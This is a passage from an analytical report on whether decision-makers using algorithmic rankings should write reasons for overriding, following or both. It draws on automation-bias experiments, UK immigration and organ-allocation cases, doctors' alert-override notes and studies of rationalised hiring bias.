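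Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, compared people who did not have to justify their judgements, people who always had to, and people who had to only when they disagreed with the aid. Always having to justify judgements improved performance when people had no aid. When they had one, it improved neither their performance nor their agreement with the aid.

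People who had to justify only their disagreements agreed with the aid more often. The results also partly supported the idea that they performed better than people who always had to justify themselves. More agreement is an improvement only if the aid is better than the person, so this result is better evidence about which choices should need a reason than about whether people became better judges of the advice. Jones and colleagues recommend that organisations require reasons only for disagreements if they want a decision aid to have more influence.

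The findings of de Langhe and colleagues suggest one possible reason: justification may mainly help people weigh separate facts consistently, which a statistical aid already does. A recruiter with a ranking is in the same position as the auditors with an aid. If so, requiring written reasons might stop improving hiring once recruiters use ranking software, even if it helped before.

Justification helped the students partly because half of their advice was bad, so they had more to gain from scrutinising it. Each suggestion was also text they could read and criticise, and some of the flaws were visible in it. A recruiter given a score of 71 out of 100 has much less to criticise and has to go back to the CV to check it.

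The effort of checking seems to matter for other safeguards too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations accompanying AI advice reduced reliance on bad advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. If a recruiter has to reread the whole application to check the ranking, requiring a one-sentence reason may not be enough to make them do it.

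### Making people think without making them write

Medicine and aviation had long used checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Later work on cognitive forcing, including the experiment with students, builds on that paper.

The results come from 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident it was. The rest used one of three forcing designs, in which they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it, made their own choice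 first and could then revise it, or waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, the forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. Still, people with no AI did far better on those questions than any group that saw the wrong suggestions.

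Across all questions, people scored about the same with the forcing designs as when they saw the suggestion immediately. If they caught more of the AI's errors, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing may have prevented some mistakes and caused others, and a trial that counted only the errors people caught would have made it look like a clear success.

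The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work. Among those who don't, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. People also tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. Recruiters who dislike writing may similarly get little from a reasons requirement and look for ways around it.

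The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports making people wait for advice, or decide before seeing it, at least as a way of reducing deference to bad suggestions. None of the designs they reported asked for a written reason or told people to look for faults in the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment as requiring users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, which makes it seem better evidence for written reasons than it is.

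Forcing does not always achieve even that. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person study of psychiatric decisions about patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants less inclined towards effortful thinking. Judging a patient's risk of violence is closer than choosing a substitute for rice to the work of a parole board or a child welfare office.

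### Expecting to answer for an automated decision

Research on accountability with automation began largely in aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, illustrates how strongly people can defer to an automated aid. In one experiment, 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges and a map in a simulated flying task. Half had a monitoring aid that told them when to act. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

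Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the instruments, and participants followed 3.9 of these on average. Only one participant followed none, and 23% followed all six. Participants knew the aid made mistakes. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. A recruiter could likewise write a sensible paragraph about the ranking's limits and still follow the ranking when the CV contradicts it.

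The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But on the six events where the aid failed to alert them, they missed 2.4 on average, while students without it missed 0.2.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. In their 2000 experiment, which also used a simulated flying task, students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias and checked the automated aid against other information more often.

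*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared when they were held accountable. This is promising because accountability seems to have mattered more when the advice was worse.

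Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, first published in 1998, reports a study in which pilots flew simulated flights with automation that sometimes failed. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more than the others, whatever the experimenters had told them. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also links lower automation bias to people's own sense of accountability.

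The link between feeling accountable and checking more may not be causal. Careful pilots may do both, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable would not make him careful. Pilots also know that mistakes can kill people, so an experimenter's announcement may have added little to their sense of responsibility. Recruiters and benefits officials are professionals too, and they could respond more like the pilots than the students.

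People in these aviation experiments were accountable for their overall performance but did not write a reason for each decision. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of expecting scrutiny, but provide little evidence about the effect of writing reasons.

### Choosing applicants from a dashboard

The experiment closest to the recruiter's situation is *Check the box!* (2023), by Kupfer and colleagues at the University of Graz. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, imagined that they worked in human resources. They used a dashboard that rated ten job applicants, apparently with AI, and had to choose and rank the best five. They did this for two jobs, head of marketing and manager of a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each.

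The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants who lacked an essential qualification scored too high, and one scored too low because the system had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening an applicant's profile.

One group got basic instructions, and another also got a warning that systems like this make mistakes. The researchers told a third group that data protection law required them to check the ratings and that they were responsible for the decision. They also told this group that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, but nobody asked any.

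| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, marketing job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, facility job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Detailed pages opened, marketing job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, facility job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |

The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on how much people checked or how well they chose, although people who saw it were more likely to say that a sense of responsibility had led them to check the ratings. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures, including the number of detailed pages opened for the marketing job, but did not significantly improve the choices either.

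In all groups, participants who spent longer in the applicants' profiles and opened more pages tended to choose better. This doesn't prove that making everyone check the profiles would improve their choices, since more conscientious people may both check more and choose better.

The experiment is weak evidence against written reasons. Participants expected to explain themselves but never had to explain a decision about a particular applicant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The task was also fairly easy, as even those with basic instructions chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have made people feel responsible for the result instead of the process, although telling people to expect questions about their reasoning emphasised the process.

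A second article, *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), shows more clearly how people used the dashboard. Its number of participants, their average age, the two jobs and the software all match those in the first article, and the two teams share several members. Both articles almost certainly analyse the same experiment, so they should count only once as evidence that reminders of responsibility don't help.

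In the marketing task, 36 participants looked most at the top-ranked applicant and little at those near the bottom. Participants who spread their attention evenly across the ten applicants chose better than those who concentrated on a few. The reminder of responsibility did not change this relationship.

In 31 of the 186 selections, participants opened no applicant profiles, and all 31 contained errors. A reasons requirement most needs to change decisions like these. People who have to explain each choice might open the profile to find something to write. But the first page already showed a few keywords from each CV, which would be enough to write a plausible sentence about an applicant's qualifications.

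Malin and colleagues recommend changing the display, for instance by showing the preferred applicants in random order. This would address the uneven attention directly, whereas recruiters would write a reason only after deciding whose profile to open.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have compared the outcomes of decisions by working recruiters or officials who had to write down why they followed or overrode a ranking with those of colleagues who didn't. The students wrote reasons but did not rank people, the participants in Graz ranked people without writing reasons, and the forecasters and auditors judged numbers rather than applicants who might appeal.

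The students could also judge each suggestion separately. If there are only ten interview slots, inviting the applicant ranked 40th means rejecting someone else, so an honest reason would have to compare the two. Nobody has tested whether people writing reasons make that comparison or only praise the applicant they chose.

It is also unclear how long any benefit would last. The students wrote eight reasons in one sitting, and some were already repeating themselves. A recruiter who handles 200 applications a week could be reusing stock phrases within a month. The antibiotic trial showed that asking for reasons can keep working for 18 months, but the doctors in that trial had no algorithm to defer to.

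Decision-makers could now also have software write their reasons. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, 46% of the students in the main comparison said they had used AI while drafting their proposals, before the researchers asked for any reasons. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to justify a choice, the written record may look better than anything the students wrote, while the recruiter may have thought less about the applicant. Liu found that delegating reasons to another person reinforced bias, but no experiment has tested how delegating them to an AI affects people's use of a ranking.

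Employers and teachers are adopting written reasons before better evidence is available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists documenting reasons for both agreement and disagreement among the "known" remedies for automation bias. Some Australian university instructors require students to log every decision about an AI output with a justification of 50 to 75 words, according to a news report that Tao and colleagues cite. In a 2026 study of Saudi students by Alshehri and colleagues, a course that included such logs improved students' writing fluency and their ratings of their own critical thinking. The course also taught students how to work with AI, so the logs may have contributed little or nothing to these gains.

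## Should reasons be required for overriding, for following, or for both?

Immigration enforcement officials in the UK must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation from a Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), but not when they accept one. The tool recommends what to do next about people who are subject to immigration control.

The Home Office's IPIC tool uses "business rules" to select cases that meet set conditions, including conditions that rule cases out, and lists them in order of priority. The screens in the *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) show details such as the person's gender and nationality, and let the official accept the task, reject it or put it on hold. An official who accepts it is confirming that the immigration action is appropriate. Officials have to write something to spare a person the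 action, but not to go ahead with it.

*Automating the hostile environment*, an article by Privacy International, a London charity that obtained training documents for the tool, argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. Officials with targets to meet and a backlog of cases may accept simply because it is less work. The charity also objects that officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. This difference is weaker evidence of a push towards accepting, since officials may find rejection easier to choose when it is more reversible. But it does make a mistaken acceptance harder to undo.

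The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information and data protection in the UK, decided a dispute over access to Home Office documents in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office told the ICO that staff are "encouraged to reject" recommendations they consider inappropriate and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because an official must still enter the action in the main casework system. It also said that IPIC suggests only which case to work on next, never whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this account and let the Home Office withhold parts of the documents, but it did not rule on whether officials review recommendations properly.

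The two accounts are compatible on the main point. An official whose managers encourage rejections may still accept a doubtful recommendation because rejecting it takes longer. Officials with no target for acceptances could still have targets for the number of cases they handle, which would give them more reason to avoid extra typing. The Home Office's point about the casework system is stronger. If entering an accepted action takes longer than explaining a rejection, accepting could be more work overall.

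On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a data protection complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a tool for reviewing the GPS tagging of migrants. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025) describes requiring reasons only for rejecting a recommendation as a "design nudge" that discourages fair scrutiny. Privacy International also argues in the complaint that human review is so weak that some decisions may count as solely automated. In a Privacy International press release (2025), a solicitor whose firm represents affected migrants says officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations "without any reasons given". Because the rule allows this, the missing reasons don't show whether those officials thought about the case.

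Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. The ICO had apparently not published a ruling by early December 2026, and the charity's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), lists no outcome. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still includes IPIC among the tools that the immigration system is trying out or using.

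In November 2026, the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a system for border watch lists that is separate from IPIC. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), border staff could not correct wrong records themselves and had no dedicated system for reporting them. Their instructions also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. Because reporting was so difficult, a low number of error reports would have been poor evidence that the data were accurate, and the same is true of a low number of rejections in IPIC.

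### How an extra sentence can change a decision

In a simple model, requiring reasons for only one choice can change decisions without changing anyone's opinion of the case. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the person making it and a wrong one is worth 0. Let p be the person's estimate of the chance that overriding is right, so the chance that following is right is 1 − p. Let c_o and c_f be the burden of writing a reason for overriding and for following, measured on the same scale. A burden of 0.2 means the person would accept a chance of being right that is 20 percentage points lower to avoid writing the reason.

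value of overriding = p − c_o

value of following = (1 − p) − c_f

Overriding is worth more when

p > (1 + c_o − c_f) / 2

If nobody has to write anything, c_o and c_f are both zero and the threshold is 0.5, so the person overrides whenever overriding seems more likely than not to be right. If only overrides need a reason, with c_o = 0.2 and c_f = 0, the threshold rises to 0.6. A recruiter who sees a 55% chance that number 40 deserves the slot more than number 10 would have invited number 40 before the rule. Under the rule she invites number 10, even though she still thinks number 40 is probably the better choice.

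If having to write a reason also lowers the payoff of following by 0.2, the threshold returns to 0.5. The recruiter has to write a reason either way, so the work no longer affects her choice. A two-sided requirement can therefore improve decisions only by improving her estimate of p. The students in Tao and colleagues' study had to explain both acceptances and rejections, so their results are at least consistent with that kind of improvement. If writing doesn't improve the estimate, the recruiter makes the same decisions as before and has less time for other work.

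Requiring reasons for both choices doesn't guarantee equal burdens, though. "Ranked in the top ten" takes a few seconds to write and nobody is likely to question it, while an honest reason for choosing number 40 may take several minutes. With c_o = 0.2 and c_f = 0.05, the threshold is 0.575, so most of the tilt toward following the ranking remains. To remove it, the employer would have to reject "ranked in the top ten" as a reason and ask for one about the applicant.

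The burden includes finding the evidence, waiting for a supervisor's approval and dreading an awkward conversation, as well as typing. The Allegheny call workers who needed approval not to investigate a high-scoring report faced this kind of burden, as did the Polish advisers who expected to have to explain themselves. If the burden of overriding exceeds the burden of following by at least 1, the threshold reaches 100% and the person never overrides, even when certain that the software is wrong.

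### When a tilt helps

Whether a higher threshold for overriding improves decisions depends on how accurately people estimate the chance that overriding is right. Suppose a recruiter makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. She sees a 20% chance that overriding is right in 60 of them, a 55% chance in 20 and an 80% chance in the other 20. If the threshold is 50%, she overrides in 40 cases. If it is raised to 60%, she overrides only in the 20 where she sees an 80% chance.

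The table gives the expected number of correct decisions in three situations. In the first, her estimates are accurate. In the second, she is overconfident, so her 55% estimate should be 35% and her 80% estimate should be 60%. In the third, the software undervalues certain applicants and she only partly suspects it, so her 55% estimate should be 75%.

| | Follow the ranking every time | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
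|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | 61 | 75 | 73 |
| Overconfident recruiter | 69 | 67 | 73 |
| Biased ranking, only half suspected | 57 | 79 | 69 |

With the tilt toward following the ranking, the accurate recruiter makes two fewer correct decisions. The overconfident one makes six more, which takes her from slightly worse than the ranking to slightly better. But when the ranking is biased, the tilt leads to ten fewer correct decisions, because in most of the cases where she gives way, her doubts were right.

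The hiring managers Hoffman and colleagues studied and most of the bail judges look more like the overconfident recruiter, since their overrides made results worse on average. People may also discount good advice merely because it comes from software. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) describes an experiment by Önkal and colleagues in which 130 graduate business students predicted stock prices. The students gave the same forecast less weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human. Making overrides take more effort would partly offset such a prejudice.

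Requiring reasons only for overrides is a crude remedy for overconfidence. It prevents the overrides people feel least sure about, which may not be the worst ones. A judge who is certain that living out of state makes a defendant dangerous will write that down and override anyway. The requirement also applies to everyone, including people with good judgment, and the court that employed the bail judges could not reliably tell which of them to trust.

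Requiring reasons only for overrides is also a problem when a ranking is biased, because the same error recurs across many cases. If a scoring rule misreads one job title, a recruiter may find the error in 50 applications and have to explain it 50 times. An official who accepts the first ten such errors and overrides only the eleventh, with reasons, leaves a record in which the fault looks rare. Privacy International argues that IPIC's option to filter cases by nationality could lead to discrimination. If it did, the officials handling the most affected cases would have the most overrides to explain.

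So far the model has treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Let h_f be the harm done by wrongly following and h_o the harm done by wrongly overriding. Leaving out writing costs, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

p > h_o / (h_o + h_f)

Suppose that wrongly starting enforcement action is three times as harmful as wrongly leaving a case for later. An official should then override a recommendation to start enforcement whenever there is more than a 25% chance that it is wrong. An official who needs to be 60% sure before overriding would go ahead with many actions that they should have stopped. Someone who thinks missed enforcement is worse would reverse the numbers and might welcome this bias towards following recommendations. The Home Office could also reply that accepting a recommendation is only an early step and that someone can stop the action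 later. Which choice should need a reason therefore depends partly on a judgement about harm, which experiments on automation bias cannot provide.

### Who takes the blame?

Blame can tilt decisions even when nobody has to write anything, because following the software can feel safer than departing from it. Suppose that a wrong override carries an extra penalty b, which a wrong decision to follow does not. The threshold becomes

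p > (1 + b + c_o − c_f) / (2 + b)

With b = 0.5 and no writing costs, the threshold for overriding is 0.6, the same as with b = 0 and a writing cost of 0.2 on overrides alone. With both b = 0.5 and that writing cost, it is 0.68. An employer that requires reasons only for overrides because the burden seems small may therefore be adding to an existing tilt toward following the ranking.

The best evidence that a recommendation protects decision-makers from blame comes from Albright's bail study, in which adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. If judges had used the algorithm only for information about defendants, the recommendations should have made little difference, so Albright's explanation that they let judges share blame is plausible.

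The study observed what judges decided, though, not who got blamed. Judges might also follow a recommendation because they take it as a sign of what the court system expects, or because agreeing is easy when they are busy. A judge who follows recommendations to avoid blame may be less comfortable doing so if she must defend them in writing under her own name, but a judge who wants to do what the court system expects could simply write that she followed the recommendation.

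The study also shows that protecting judges from blame can be useful. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges who fear blame therefore have a reason to detain too many people, and a lenient recommendation makes release less risky for them. Requiring reasons for following lenient recommendations could weaken this protection where it offsets the tendency to detain too many people.

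Evidence from personnel decisions is weaker. Maasland and Weißmüller ran an online experiment with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to test whether people use algorithms to avoid responsibility for unpleasant decisions. Participants read about either promoting or dismissing staff and could delegate the decision to an algorithm. If they delegated to avoid blame, they should have delegated dismissals more often than promotions.

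They did tend to, but the tendency depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm beforehand and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. Their aversion to algorithms influenced them more than any wish to avoid blame. The participants had no real staff to dismiss and no boss to answer to, so the experiment may understate how much people want protection from blame at work. It also concerned handing over a decision entirely, while a recruiter who follows a ranking still makes the decision. The results are a reason not to assume that every recruiter who follows the software does so to avoid blame, and the balance between aversion and blame may differ between workplaces.

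Written reasons can change who gets blamed. If only overrides require reasons, an override that goes wrong leaves a signed explanation for a manager to criticise, while a wrong decision to follow the ranking leaves none. This would raise b as well as c_o. But a good reason can protect the person who wrote it. A recruiter who noted that number 40 had run a similar warehouse for six years can show that the choice was sensible even if the new employee leaves after a month. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether managers ask about the reasoning or only about the result.

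In principle, an employer could use one bias to cancel another. With b = 0.5, the threshold returns to 0.5 if the burden of explaining a decision is 0.25 greater for following than for overriding. No employer could measure these quantities precisely, but the calculation shows that requiring reasons only for following can sometimes be the neutral policy.

### Four possible triggers

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a year, its staff override the software in 20% of them, and each reason takes three minutes to write. The table compares four rules, assuming for simplicity that none of them changes the override rate. The thresholds are based on a writing cost of 0.2 wherever someone must give a reason, and no difference in blame.

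| Reasons required for | Reasons a year | Staff time | Threshold for overriding | What the records can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 2,000 | 100 hours | 0.6 | Faults that staff noticed in the software; nothing about why they followed it |
| Following only | 8,000 | 400 hours | 0.4 | Whether staff can justify following; nothing about why they overrode |
| Both | 10,000 | 500 hours | 0.5 | Reasons for both choices in every case |
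| A random 10% of both | 1,000 | 50 hours | 0.5 | Patterns in both choices, but no reason in most individual cases |

#### Overrides only

Requiring reasons only for overrides suits an organisation with good evidence that its ranking outperforms its staff and that staff override it too often. Jones and colleagues recommended this rule to organisations that want a decision aid to have more influence, and forecasters in Goodwin's study made better use of a reliable forecast when they had to explain changing it. The rule also takes little effort to follow, and it concentrates the writing on cases where the person may have information that the software lacks.

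A rule that requires reasons only for overrides can produce records that mislead an auditor. Suppose that 300 override notes mention gaps in employment. The auditor can't tell whether recruiters treat gaps consistently, because they may have ignored the same gaps in thousands of applicants when they followed the ranking. And if the number of overrides falls after the rule begins, the auditor can't tell from the records whether staff stopped making bad overrides or good ones.

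#### Following only

Requiring reasons for following the software can make sense where staff defer to it too much, or where the organisation knows that the software has a fault but can't replace it yet. This reverses the usual burden, so that accepting the software's answer takes some work. Citron proposed applying this idea to public agencies, where hearing officers would have to explain their reliance on an automated decision.

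At a threshold of 0.4, though, the rule encourages people to override when they think the software is probably right. Someone clearing a backlog of yes-or-no recommendations could reject them just to avoid typing. A recruiter working from a ranked list is less likely to do this, because overriding means finding another applicant for the slot. The rule also fails to collect the notes that may be most useful for improving the software, those about what it missed. And since staff follow most recommendations in most systems, it requires nearly as much writing as asking for reasons every time.

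#### Both

Requiring reasons for both choices makes most sense where decisions are few and serious, such as parole or the final choice between two job candidates. Each person affected can then get a reason written when the decision was made, and an appeal body has one to review whether the official followed or overrode the ranking. It is also the safest rule when nobody knows whether staff trust the software too much or too little, because it doesn't need to push them in either direction.

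The case for requiring so much writing depends on it improving judgement. The recruiter with accurate estimates made 75 correct decisions, and in 20 cases she thought overriding had a 55% chance of being right. If writing makes her look again, she might find that the chance is 85% in ten of those cases and 25% in the other ten. She would then override only in the first ten, and her expected total would rise to 80 without any tilt towards following or overriding. If she writes "strong candidate" 100 times without looking again, the total stays at 75.

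#### A random sample of both

For large volumes of routine decisions, requiring reasons in a sample of one in ten cases gives an organisation evidence about both choices for a tenth of the effort. It also reduces any bias towards the choice whose reason is easier to write, as long as staff don't know in advance which cases the system will pick, because they then expect only a tenth of the effort for either choice. If the effort of writing a reason is c_o = 0.2 for overriding and c_f = 0.05 for following, sampling lowers the threshold for overriding from 0.575 to 0.5075.

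It also matters when staff learn that a case is in the sample. If they learn before deciding, they can write their reasons first, as the more successful of Liu's judges did, but they may take care only over those cases. If they learn afterwards, they have an incentive to be careful every time, but they will be writing to defend a choice they have already made.

Sampling does little to help an individual challenge a decision, because nine out of ten files contain no reason. The organisation would need another way to explain those decisions on appeal. In its first reply to the request for documents, quoted in the ICO notice, the Home Office said that it checks IPIC's data and business rules every year by drawing a random sample of data from a feature or rule. Asking officials to explain a random sample of their acceptances would also test their review of the recommendations.

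An organisation could also require reasons for every override and for a sample of the decisions to follow the software. If it sampled 5% of the followed recommendations in the example, staff would spend 120 hours a year writing 2,400 reasons. The records would cover both choices, but the threshold would barely move, from 0.6 to 0.595, because someone who follows the software would still usually not have to write a reason.

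## What do the recorded reasons say, and can a reviewer rely on them?

Nobody seems to have published a study of the notes recruiters write about a ranking. Researchers have studied doctors' notes, because prescribing software has collected reasons for decades. A doctor who overrides a warning, for example that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes, often has to enter a reason. Only overrides carry this requirement. These warnings are also algorithmic advice, though simpler than a ranking of 200 people, and busy doctors and recruiters both have a motive to type as little as possible.

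### What doctors enter when they override an alert

*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle et al., 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres. Prescribers had to enter a reason to override the most serious alerts, but 53% of the entries for those alerts contained no reason, presumably because the software accepted almost any text. The researchers rated only 20% of the entries as useful to someone checking the order. When prescribers did give a reason, they often wrote that the patient was already taking the combination or that they were monitoring the patient.

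In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) checked the reasons given for 496 overrides against the patients' records. The overrides came from the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. The researchers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of these, the provider had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed monitoring in only 43. In another 78 cases, providers reported that the patient had taken the two drugs together before, but the researchers found nothing in the records to confirm it.

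Those 78 unconfirmed reasons may still have been true, since another doctor may have prescribed the drugs. It is harder to excuse the doctors who wrote "will monitor" and then didn't. But the researchers judged these overrides appropriate, so a sound decision can come with an unreliable reason. A reviewer would have undone many good decisions by reversing every override with a bad note, and would have missed the patients nobody was monitoring by trusting "will monitor". The sample came from the doctors with the most overrides, so other doctors may follow through more often.

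### Free text or a list?

Reason codes prevent blank entries because the doctor has to pick one. They are also quick to enter and easy to count, but their usefulness depends on the list. Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the codes in use at ten clinical sites and found 177 different ones. One site offered three codes and another offered 100, and many sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions.

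For 78% of all overrides, doctors gave one of three kinds of reason: they would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. The last two nearly restate the decision. Any doctor who overrides an alert in good faith thinks the benefit outweighs the risk, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from that reason beyond the fact of the override. In hiring, the equivalent would be "stronger candidate overall".

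Free text is slower to read and much of it is useless, but it lets people give reasons that the designers of a list never thought of. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron and colleagues (2019) searched the comments doctors left when overriding alerts, because they suspected that some alerts in their hospitals' software were malfunctioning. Of the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, 62 were broken and another 13 could have been improved.

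They then tested ways of finding the broken rules automatically. Ranking the rules by number of comments put eight broken ones in the top 20, fewer than the ten or so expected from picking 20 at random. Ranking them by how often the comments contained irritated words put 16 broken ones in the top 20.

This is the best evidence that reason records can improve software, though the improvement depended on someone reading them. Doctors had recorded their complaints in the system, but many of the rules stayed broken until the researchers read them. A "software error" code might have worked as well if the list had included one, but it would not have described the error.

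### The code for skipping a patient

When a donor's organ becomes available in the US, software ranks the compatible patients, and the local procurement organisation is supposed to offer the organ in that order. If it skips patients, it records a reason code. Some skipping is legitimate, because federal rules allow an organ to go to any suitable patient if it would otherwise be wasted.

For years, officials rarely skipped patients on the transplant waiting lists. *Organ Transplant System "in Chaos" as Waiting Lists Are Ignored* (*The New York Times*, 2025) reported that they did so in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share of a few years earlier. In August 2024, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the system, told the network that runs it to produce a plan for dealing with the practice.

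The codes made the growth visible but evidently did not stop it, and they did not show whether it was justified. One code, for instance, records that the organisation tried to place the organ quickly, but not whether the organ was really at risk. To judge that, a reviewer would need the details of the organ and the time already lost, and would have to compare them with those for organs that went to patients in the normal order.

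The official justification for skipping patients, that it saves organs, can be roughly tested against figures for the whole system. If it were true, the share of organs thrown away should have fallen as skipping became common, but it rose. Skipping may still have saved some organs, because procurement organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which are harder to place. No one looking at a single recorded code could have raised the question of whether skipping saves organs overall.

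### Standard wording in Canadian visa refusals

Canadian visa officers decide large numbers of applications with the help of Chinook, a tool the immigration department built on Microsoft Excel. It displays many applicants' details in rows and helps officers write refusal notes from standard wording. The department says that the officer makes the decision and that Chinook does not recommend one, so it is not an algorithmic ranking, but it is still a good example of what happens to reasons when software makes them easy to produce.

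Applicants have argued in court that reasons assembled in this way cannot be genuine, but the Federal Court declined to decide cases on that ground. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit complained that software had produced his refusal. The court found that an officer had made the decision, even if the software had assembled some of the material. It upheld the refusal because the decision was reasonable on the record, and said that asking instead whether artificial intelligence had played a part would "elevate process over substance".

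Officers' reasons must still meet legal requirements. In *Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court held that reasons must deal with the main issues and evidence, and that a court should not invent a justification the official never gave. The Federal Court applied this in *Patel v Canada* (2020) to a student whose application was refused. It accepted that visa officers work under heavy pressure and may give short reasons, but held that those reasons must respond to the facts the applicant presented.

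A stock sentence can be adequate if it fits the applicant's file. "The applicant has weak family ties at home" is adequate for someone whose close relatives all live in Canada, but not for someone who is leaving a husband and two children behind. The court compares the sentence with the file and doesn't ask how long the officer thought about it. However, the court sees only the refusals that applicants can afford to challenge, so a judge who sees one file can't tell whether the officer pasted the same sentence into a thousand others.

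### Specific, accurate and beside the point

A reason that is true and specific to the candidate can mislead reviewers more than stock wording, which they can at least recognise. This happens when the decision-maker would have found an equally good reason for the opposite choice.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on hiring and college admissions, none of which involved an algorithm. In the first, male students chose a candidate for a job at a construction company. One of the two strongest candidates had more education and the other had more experience. The researchers varied which of them was a man, and did not tell some participants the candidates' sex.

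| | Chose the more educated candidate | Ranked education as the most important criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sex not shown | 76% | 48% |
| More educated candidate was a man | 75% | 50% |
| More educated candidate was a woman | 43% | 22% |

Half the students considered education important when a man had more of it, but fewer than a quarter did when a woman had more. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022), written for employers, describes the pattern as people choosing the man either way and changing the rationale to fit. Each student's reason would have looked reasonable on its own. The man with nine years on building sites did have more experience, which is a sensible thing to want. A reviewer could see the bias only by comparing the students' answers across the versions.

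*Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), a later paper by three of the same researchers and a colleague, suggests that people often don't know they are doing this. Participants' level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified the choice. The second study found that the justifications arose while people were evaluating the candidates and were not just made up afterwards. A recruiter who works like this will sincerely believe the reason she writes down, so telling her to be honest won't change it.

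Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) reported something similar in *Constructed Criteria*. Participants considered applicants for police chief, some streetwise but with little formal education and others educated but without street experience. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever the man had, though they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

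That result has not held up well. A much larger replication, published in 2020, found that male evaluators favoured women for the same job. Overall, participants did not shift their criteria in favour of either sex. Those who considered themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women. Some participants may have guessed what the study was about, because people who had taken part in similar research were more likely to favour women.

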